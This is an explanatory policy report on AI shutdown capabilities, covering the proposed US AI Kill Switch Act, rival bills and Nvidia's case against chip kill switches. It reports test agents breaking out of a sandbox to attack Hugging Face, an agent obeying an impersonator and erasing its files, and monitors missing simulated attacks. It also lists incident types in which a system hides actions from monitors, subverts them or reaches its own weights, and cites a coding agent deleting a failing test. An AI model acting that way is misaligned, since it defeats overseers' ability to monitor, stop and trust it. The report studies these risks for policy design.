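# Kill switches for dual-use AI and exemptions for military systems

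## Shutdown capabilities and the AI that civilians and armed forces share

A shutdown capability, or kill switch, is the technical and organisational means to stop an AI system, or to cut off access to it, on command. Older machines have long had equivalents, such as the red button beside an escalator and the automatic shutdown system of a chemical plant. Lawmakers now want something similar for AI, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. South Korean law provides for the emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services". In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a way to halt them. A shutdown mandate is a legal duty to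 maintain a shutdown capability, to obey orders to use it, or both.

Two worries motivate such mandates. The first is that people may misuse a powerful model, for instance to break into computer networks or design a weapon. The second, which specialists call loss of control, is that a system may pursue goals its developer or operator did not intend, in a way they cannot readily stop. An incident in July 2026 made the second worry less hypothetical. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of some 1,200 AI agents, which are models that can use software tools as well as write text. The agents broke out of their test environment onto the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

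Much of the AI that a mandate would cover is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes, often with the same trained model. Legislators must therefore decide whether the mandate should apply to armed forces or include a military exemption. Such an exemption is a rule, or a gap in a rule's coverage, that leaves military or national-security AI outside the mandate. The choice depends in part on what a shutdown capability consists of and who runs each copy of the model.

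### The five parts of a shutdown capability

A bystander at an escalator can see a hazard, press the stop button without permission, and watch the steps stop. With AI, one party may see the hazard while another has the authority to stop the system and a third controls the machinery. Perez therefore separates the technical means of stopping a system from the authority to order a stop and the evidence that justifies it, and adds that a body in charge of several stopping points would also need a channel to each and a way to verify the result. That gives five parts, in order of use: the evidence that prompts a shutdown, the switch holder (the person or body able to trigger it), the channel that carries the order, the component that stops the system, and the check that it stopped.

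Evidence increasingly comes from automated monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how OpenAI rebuilt its response procedure after the Hugging Face incident. A monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Such monitors miss many attacks. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran its own monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks, the same half went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught every time.

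The party with evidence of a problem may not be the one that holds the kill switch. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and stopped it with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which ran the agents and could have halted them at the source, did not trace the attack to them until four days later. Who should hold the switch is just as unsettled for ordinary business software, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether it should be the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. For military AI, the candidates include a developer, a regulator and a commander.

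A shutdown channel can fail by not carrying out a rightful order (a blocked trigger) or by letting someone with no right to order a shutdown set one off (an unauthorised trigger). An unauthorised trigger can take very little skill. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger took the same display name as an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied without checking who he was, and on his orders it also erased its files and gave away its administrator rights.

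A shutdown can only be as selective as the mechanism used to carry it out. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July.

An operator checking a shutdown cannot tell from a model's failure to respond whether the tasks it launched have ended. The EU AI Act requires a system to come to a halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez notes, does not define that state. For an agent, what counts as safe depends on when someone stops it.

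### Six layers, and what each leaves running

A model on its own only produces output. If it writes a request to send an email, an ordinary program with access to the email account must carry the request out. An agent combines the model with such a program, and people can intervene at several points. The table adapts Perez's map of stopping points. It adds user access, treats the link to outside tools as a matter of credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account), and groups the servers that host the program with those that host the model.

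| Layer | Effect of a stop there | What it leaves running | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Blocks some or all customers | The model itself, for anyone the block does not cover | Developer or the firm deploying the model |
| Inference (running a trained model to produce outputs) | Ends new output | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out | Developer |
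| Credentials | Shuts the agent out of accounts and tools | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route | Deploying firm |
| Servers | Shuts down the machines that host the program or the model | The other half of the pair; the program can also restart elsewhere | Deploying firm, cloud company or developer |
| Chips | Withholds processors | Chips already in use, since export controls govern purchase and not operation | Chip maker or regulator |
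| Power | Cuts electricity to a site | Copies at other sites | Utility or data centre |

Stopping an AI agent at any layer does not recall messages it has sent, reverse payments it has made or restore records it has changed. Cutting the power first can corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what happened. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks and found that none of those in force covers shutdown at the level of the servers, the chips or the power supply.

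Commercial products concentrate on the upper layers. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. The switch then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. MuleSoft claims that this works even on an agent that tries to evade it, but the claim covers only agents within the product's reach, and a customer cannot use its own switch to stop agents that other people run.

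*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that switching a system off is enough when people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A single model on known infrastructure often meets all three conditions. The third becomes harder to meet as hospitals, banks or utilities come to depend on the model, because shutting it down also interrupts their services.

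### Many machines, and copies out of reach

Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it. A provider typically loads copies of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto many servers and sends each request to whichever copy is free. If one server breaks down or someone switches it off, the others take over its work. Agents are even harder to shut down because the agent's program and the model often run on servers that belong to different firms.

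A hosted model has no single plug to pull, but a developer that runs all the copies can shut them down by sending them the same command. This takes coordination, which someone has to prepare and rehearse. To make shutdown easier, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests confining large training runs to one or a few specific data centres, with a direct line to the cloud operator, who can physically shut down the hardware on request. This advice suits training better than a public service, which has to stay available to customers in many places.

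Shutdown is much harder once the weights leave the developer's machines, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The *Standards Profile* states that a developer that releases its weights, or suffers a leak, will in effect be unable to decommission the systems that others build with them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, reach a similar conclusion and emphasize prevention, through better security for weights and limits on open release. They also list a technical remedy, which is to make models that run only on particular hardware and are therefore of little use to a thief. They rate its readiness as low, a grade they reserve for ideas without a working prototype.

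A developer may also deliver a model's weights under contract to a network that somebody else runs. The model is still under control, because the network's operator can stop it, but the developer may not be able to. If the developer cannot, a mandate that binds only developers would assign the duty to a party unable to carry it out.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Designers must also decide what a system does when it loses its control channel. In a chemical plant, sensors, control logic and shutdown valves bring the process to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Perez explains that, in a common configuration, a loss of power or signal drives the process towards the same state. A system that stops when it loses its control signal or authorisation is called fail-safe. Closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to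 avoid, so engineers set the shutdown sequence beforehand.

Some attack drones in the war in Ukraine use fail-operational design, in which a system keeps working when it loses its control signal or authorisation. Their makers expect jamming to break the radio link near the target, so the drone locks on beforehand and completes its final approach without the operator.

AI systems can be fail-safe, stopping when they lose their signal, or fail-operational, continuing without it. A security executive told IT Brew that companies should give agents credentials that expire after a set time. This is a fail-safe arrangement, because an agent that nobody reauthorises loses its access. Proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence work the same way. Blocking the signal to a fail-safe system does not keep it running, but anyone who can block the signal can shut the system down. A fail-operational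 system keeps running when its signal is jammed, even if its rightful owner is trying to stop it.

### How far military and civilian AI overlap

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) buys generative AI from the companies that sell it to the public. It provides these products mainly through GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025 with Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, and it lists Starshield AI as Grok's supplier. All three products are cleared at Impact Level 5, which *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the highest authorisation for cloud environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The platform does not include Claude because of a dispute between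 Anthropic and the Pentagon over the limits the company wanted to place on military use.

The military versions stay close to the commercial ones. In its release on ChatGPT Mil, the Department of War promised "a familiar commercial experience" of chat, files and projects for planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI stressed differences in hosting. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted the company's description of a custom version that runs in authorised government cloud infrastructure, with its data isolated from the public service and not used to train commercial models. Military versions can still use civilian services, though. At launch, the Department of War advertised that Gemini for Government checks its answers against Google Search.

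The Pentagon's use of AI has grown very quickly, although officials count it in different ways. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the department had 80,000 AI users the previous December and that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people now used AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026). The daily figure is hard to believe because, at about the same time, the Department of War said just over 1.6 million personnel had ever used GenAI.mil, so nearly everyone who had tried the platform would have had to return to it daily. By the end of August, the cumulative total had passed 1.7 million, according to MeriTalk's report on the official announcement. The most recent figure, from the Pentagon's top AI officer, is more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Even allowing for loose counting, this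 is a large part of the workforce.

*The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, hold Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. These ceilings are modest by industry standards, and they are a poor measure of how much work now depends on the models. The department's users deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in the platform's first six months. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the leader of a Pentagon task force said that one agent, which the task force built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

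Commercial models also run on classified networks. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for these networks, and the defence contractor Palantir hosted Claude inside secure military systems. Within hours of the Pentagon announcing its move against Anthropic at the end of February 2026, OpenAI said it had a deal to deploy its models on classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes a model that summarised large volumes of information, sat on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Rebuilding the software around the model, passing new security reviews and retraining users takes far longer than exchanging the model itself, which a source close to Palantir called simple. Losing even a model that controls no weapon can therefore disrupt military work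 for months.

A kill switch that works on the civilian copy of a model may be missing from the military copy. A mandate written for the public version assumes that the developer can monitor traffic, order a shutdown, reach the servers and confirm that they have stopped. That is a fair assumption for the commercial ChatGPT or Gemini. In a government cloud, whether it holds depends on which of these abilities the contract leaves to the developer, and on a classified network the developer may be unable to see what the model is doing or reach the machines. Armed forces may not want the missing abilities added, because an enemy might capture a switch held by a supplier, or the supplier might use it against its customer's wishes.

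## Deciding what must be stoppable and who may order it

A shutdown mandate has to specify which companies it binds, what they must be able to stop, what justifies an order and who may give one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a fifteen-page bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers all four points. It would require certain AI companies to maintain a shutdown capability and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The text that Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July.

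### Which companies and systems the Act covers

The Act sets one size test for the technology and another for the company. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. The company must also operate the technology, or a system that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

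These tests exclude small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a young company with a dangerous model may be exempt until the model has been on sale for some time. Established developers might benefit from the same delay, because the text doesn't specify whether a new model counts as the same technology as its predecessor. If it counts as a different technology, each new model could be exempt at release, when the developer knows least about how it behaves in use.

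The Act also does not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, because the developer does not offer it to anyone. It probably does not cover a company that publishes its weights for download and hosts nothing itself. Leaving out open weights is defensible, since the publisher could not recall the copies anyway. Leaving out internal models is harder to defend, because the developer can stop them more easily than any others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI had not released.

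The Act can bind firms that did not build the model. A company whose software runs on another firm's model operates "a system that incorporates such technology", and the Act covers it if the product earns enough. The company could cut off its own customers but may be unable to stop the model on the developer's servers. A clearer mandate would assign each duty to the firm that controls the relevant part of the system.

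A dollar threshold also becomes harder to reach as cloud computing gets cheaper, so a system that the Act covers one year could fall below $100 million the next. The Secretary could correct for this when updating both definitions, which the Act requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. In each update, the Secretary must consider the cost to small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance national-security capabilities, and how developers make their weights available. This flexibility suits a fast-moving field, but it also lets a later Secretary change the bill's figures, and so widen or narrow the mandate considerably, without returning to Congress.

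### What a covered company must be able to do

Under the Act, CISA would have 90 days to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain four abilities:

- to stop inference
- to end users' access
- to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- to shut the technology down

The Act does not explain what shutting down involves beyond stopping inference and ending access. This matters most for agents, whose programs can keep running after the model stops. The Act's definition of an AI system includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously, so an agent's program may well be part of the technology that a company must be able to shut down. But if a customer runs that program on its own servers, the model's developer cannot comply. The Act does not mention credentials, although revoking them is often the quickest way to stop such an agent from doing further damage.

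The Act also describes a graduated framework, in which the response depends on how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow the model down, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down entirely. It might also move whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists slowing and disabling among the abilities that companies would have to maintain, but under the Act the Secretary only has to consider requiring them. If the final rule left them out, a company could comply without having any option between suspending individual accounts and cutting off everyone.

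The backup provision most deserves to be mandatory, because a tested fallback makes it possible to stop a model that hospitals or utilities rely on without creating a second emergency. It is also the most expensive measure on the list, because someone has to keep the older version running and check that it can handle the load.

The binding rule is due 90 days after enactment, but CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a system down. Companies could therefore be bound by the rule for three months before they see the standards.

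### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- **Interference with a shutdown:** sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down.
- **Serious harm:** conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
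- **Concealment:** the technology hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control:** the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitor and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

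Only the second kind requires any harm. This is sensible, since a system that evades its monitors warrants action before anyone dies. But the loss-of-control definition has no minimum severity. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to report success is, on a literal reading, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Companies must report every covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so CISA could receive too many trivial reports. Limiting the definition to the bill's listed examples, which are now only illustrative, could prevent this.

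The categories fit loss of control better than misuse. If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the model may be doing what its user asked, without hiding anything from a monitor. The incident would then count only if the damage reached the threshold and the conduct was "unintended by a developer or operator". That phrase leaves unclear whose intention matters if the two differ. The Act covers a system that gains access to its own weights, but the list does not include theft of the weights by a person, even though a thief could put the model just as far beyond its developer's reach.

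None of the four kinds counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and developers need to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without having to report an emergency. It is less clear whether the exclusion still applies when a test escapes. The Act defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that an agent on the open internet is no longer being red-teamed. But the Act does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the test was still under way. Broadband Breakfast treats it as an open question whether the Act would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The exclusion would be safer if it applied only while the effects stayed inside the test environment.

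### Who may order a shutdown, and how a company can contest it

A company can already stop its own system at any time, but the Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security compel it to do so. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their consent. The Act gives the Secretary of Defense no role, even though the Pentagon buys models from the same companies.

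Anadolu Agency notes that the company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers. Attackers would therefore have no government-held switch to target, but they would have a reason to forge an order, and the text does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine.

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". That standard accounts for the danger from the AI system but not the danger from stopping it. The Act directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure only when writing the general rule. To have the Secretary weigh the same risk in an emergency, a drafter would have to repeat the requirement in the section on orders.

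Once it receives an order, the company must act as soon as practicable. It has to preserve the model weights and operating records, tell operators and users about the order where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA must verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary must also send Congress a report on the incident and the action ordered, though the Act sets no deadline for it.

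A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Keeping the order in force during an appeal is right for a real emergency, because a system that has escaped control could do a great deal of damage in a week. But a mistaken order harms the company that receives it and the company's customers. The first appeal goes to the official who issued the order, who can reject it by doing nothing. The text sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so an order could outlast the danger unless the Secretary withdrew it or a court intervened. Requiring the Secretary to renew the order every few days, with fresh reasons each time, would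 still allow a fast response while limiting the damage from a mistake.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general requirements and $20 million a day for breaking its emergency provisions. The Secretary can impose fines only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and a company that corrects a minor or technical violation within 30 days of discovering it pays no fine. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its technology, so the $20 million fine would be about 14 times its daily revenue. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in more than the maximum fine each day. Against the largest developers, the stronger sanction is probably the Secretary's power to refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to intervene.

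In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to deal promptly with a cyber intrusion. He expects officials to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. He also fears companies would aim for the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

Thierer's doubt about speed has some support in the Act's text. The Secretary must learn of an incident, determine that it meets the definition and consult two other officials, and the company's report may take 15 days to arrive. An attack by AI agents could be over by then. But the Act also requires the company to maintain a shutdown capability, which it can use without waiting for an order. Thierer's objection therefore applies more to the emergency power than to the rest of the Act.

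### Other ways to allocate the power

The main rival proposals in Congress differ over who should decide and how early they may act.

| Proposal | Who decides | Ground for a stop | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | For an order, a covered incident that has already occurred | Restrict, suspend or shut down a system |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgement | Trigger the kill switch |
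| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend or restrict a company's AI development |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | What the system is capable of | Refuse approval or supervise the system's destruction |

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports Paul's worry that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and the software doctors use to analyse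 prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

The House bill's size tests partly meet Paul's objection, because a small maker of prescription software would have no duties under the bill. But if the company's product runs on a large developer's model, an order to shut down that model would stop the product too.

Leaving the switch with the company avoids political misuse, and the developer usually knows its system best. But this arrangement relies on a business to cut off its own revenue, perhaps based on evidence that only outsiders have. A government power to order a shutdown is most useful when the company is unaware of the danger or unwilling to act on it.

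The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the government step in sooner, before any incident has happened. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. Because the power covers development, it could reach the internal models that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. But its test is vaguer. Officials can establish whether a system hid its actions from a monitor, but judging whether a catastrophe is imminent requires a forecast, and experts are likely to disagree about it. The bill would also set up independent assessments of AI companies, which could give the Secretary better evidence for such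 a forecast.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning artificial superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands, according to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Companies that break the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

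A ban on superintelligence depends heavily on how it defines the term, and the sponsors of one such bill changed their definition within three weeks. When Sanders and Casar announced the plan on 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their release introducing the bill on 23 September described a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. The change matters because the penalty is prison, and the later wording leaves out systems that merely equal people, which could be a large class.

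These bills also differ on which part of government has the right expertise. CISA deals with intrusions into computer networks every day, but judging whether a model is concealing its intentions takes a different skill. Commerce contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would develop ways of discovering and controlling AI agents under another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. A new department could recruit people with the right skills, but it would take a long time to be ready to act. In the United Kingdom, a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would put the matter into cyber-security law, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

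### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, he or another member will have to reintroduce it.

Its sponsors will be better placed in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and chose Lieu as chair of their House caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post there. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Moran will co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety and innovation. They also describe a plan in which Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, calls for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

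Lawmakers have not agreed on a text, despite support for the general idea. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* lists the kill switch among several leading proposals and reports no clear consensus on which could make it into a final law. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Lawmakers also have not settled whether federal rules should override state ones. Lieu would accept a federal minimum that states can exceed, but not a ceiling.

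President Trump, who prefers that the industry police itself, is the larger obstacle. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. If Trump vetoed a shutdown mandate, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so supporters would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted with them.

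### The Commerce order of June 2026

The US government has already caused one large shutdown without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order against foreign users under export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone. The models were not fully back for 19 days.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not necessarily have prevented this. It requires companies to be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, but a company can only suspend a group it can identify. To carry out an order based on nationality, the company would need reliable information about the citizenship of every user, including people who reach the model through another firm's product. Collecting that information takes time and intrudes on privacy, and a legislature may reasonably decide against it. In that case, officials should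 have to find out what an order will switch off before they issue it. The Act requires the company to notify users of the likely effects, but only after the order arrives.

The Act's threshold for an order would have been a stronger safeguard. Homeland Security could act only on a covered incident, and all four kinds concern how a system behaves or whether someone has interfered with its shutdown, not the nationality of its users. The Act gives officials no power to stop a model that is working as intended, even if they fear that foreign users will learn something dangerous from it.

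The Act's appeal procedure would have been less help. A company that received an order on 12 June and petitioned at the last permitted moment would have had an answer by 19 June, with silence counting as a refusal. The deadline for going to court would have fallen on 11 August, almost six weeks after Anthropic's models were fully back. A court can act sooner if a company files at once, but the Act does not require it to. For customers who depend on a model daily, the standard officials must meet before issuing an order therefore matters more than the review afterwards.

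Even a careful standard protects only against orders made under the law that contains it. The Act does not make its procedure the only way to shut down a system, so Commerce could still restrict a model through export controls without a covered incident, a 48-hour petition or any duty under the Act to report to Congress. To make those protections hold, a drafter would have to apply them to any federal order that has the effect of shutting down a covered system.

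## Securing the switch against human attackers

Legal limits on shutdown orders bind officials, but a hacker or a bribed employee can ignore them, so a kill switch also needs technical and organisational protection. It is an unusually good target because one successful attack stops every system that depends on the model it controls. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a hundred hospitals, banks and utilities would normally have to break into each of them. If they all depend on the same hosted model, triggering its kill switch disrupts them all at once, however good their own defences are.

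A hostile state that has secretly gained access to a kill switch has a reason to wait for a war or a large cyberattack before using it, because that is when the victims most need their systems and have the fewest people free to restore them. Years without an incident are therefore weak evidence that a switch is secure.

The damage an attacker can do by triggering a false shutdown depends on how much the switch covers and how quickly the operator can reverse the shutdown. An attacker gains far more from an outage of several days than from one of ten minutes. A mandate that requires companies to rehearse shutdowns should also require them to rehearse restarts.

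### Who might attack the switch

Some attackers want an unauthorised trigger and others a blocked one. The same attacker may want either, depending on whose system it is.

| Attacker | Reason to set off a shutdown | Reason to block one | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | To disrupt an opponent during a crisis | To keep stolen models or smuggled chips running | Approval by several organisations, separate keys for separate systems |
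| Criminal | To extort money from the operator | To go on using a model for fraud or intrusion | Strict checks on every order, fast restart |
| Insider | Revenge, money or conviction | To protect a project or its revenue | No one able to act alone, logs that someone else reviews |
| Coerced keyholder | Threats, blackmail or pressure from a foreign government | The same | Keyholders in different places, enough of them to act without the one under pressure |
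| Government misusing lawful power | To punish a company or silence its users | To shield a favoured company | Narrow legal grounds, courts, keyholders outside the government |

Cryptography cannot detect when officials misuse their lawful power, because their orders carry genuine signatures. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order showed that officials can take a model away from its users without hacking anything.

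Each extra check on a shutdown order makes an unauthorised shutdown less likely, but it also raises the chance that a legitimate one will be blocked. Designers of nuclear weapon locks face a similar trade-off. Which failure is worse depends on the system. A false shutdown may be the greater danger if the model supports emergency care, while a missed shutdown may be worse if an agent is attacking other people's networks.

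### Nvidia's case against kill switches in chips

Most mandates would leave the kill switch with the company that runs the model. Some researchers also want one in the chips, because a hardware lock could still work after the developer loses control of the weights.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposes kill switches. It set out its case in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer.

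Nvidia's main objection is that a kill switch is a deliberate weakness, "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It contrasts this with the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two serious processor flaws, when governments and manufacturers worked together to remove the risk. Nvidia also argues that good security uses several layers, so that no one weakness can bring down a system, whereas a hardware switch creates a single point of failure. The consequences could be widespread because Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems as well as data centres.

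Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 project of the US National Security Agency, as a precedent. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government access through key escrow, in which an outside party holds copies of the keys. According to Nvidia, researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the government's access undermined users' confidence in it.

Nvidia likens a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It rejects a comparison with remote wipe on phones because the phone's owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

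These objections apply much less to a hosted model. Its developer can already stop it, so requiring the developer to maintain that ability gives a hacker little extra to exploit. A hardware switch, by contrast, creates a new power over equipment that somebody else has bought.

### China's suspicions about the H20

Nvidia was also answering an accusation from Beijing. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops to explain 'backdoor safety'* that the regulator demanded supporting documents and an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". It cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to locate its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that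 would let anyone access or control them.

China Daily (2025) relayed the regulator's claim that remote-shutdown technology had matured, but this does not show that the H20 contains it. The regulator also said, correctly, that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. A buyer cannot easily prove that a chip has no hidden switch, so a public debate in Washington about requiring one is enough to raise doubts.

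*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Beijing uses American controls to justify investment in its own chipmakers. It expects other customers to look for suppliers they consider more neutral, and notes that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives to the Clipper chip on grounds of privacy and sovereignty. If that happened again, a chip-level switch would gradually undermine itself by driving customers to chips it could not disable.

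### What supporters of chip controls reply

Not everyone who favours controls on chips defends kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, agrees with Nvidia that chips should not have them. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a bill of that name, which would require companies to verify that advanced chips have not been smuggled. One method measures how long a signal takes to travel, which locates a chip to within about 50 miles. The group sees three differences from the Clipper chip:

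- the check needs only a software update
- it cannot read the customer's data
- companies would run it openly, with no secret government programme

This is a good defence of location checks, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to switch chips off. The group quotes a clause under which the bill does not require a kill switch. But the bill also directs the Commerce Department to assess whether further mechanisms, including a kill switch, are needed, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The version described in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* would require location tracking or inventory monitoring.

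Nvidia has accepted some tracking of its chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify which chips they have and where those chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

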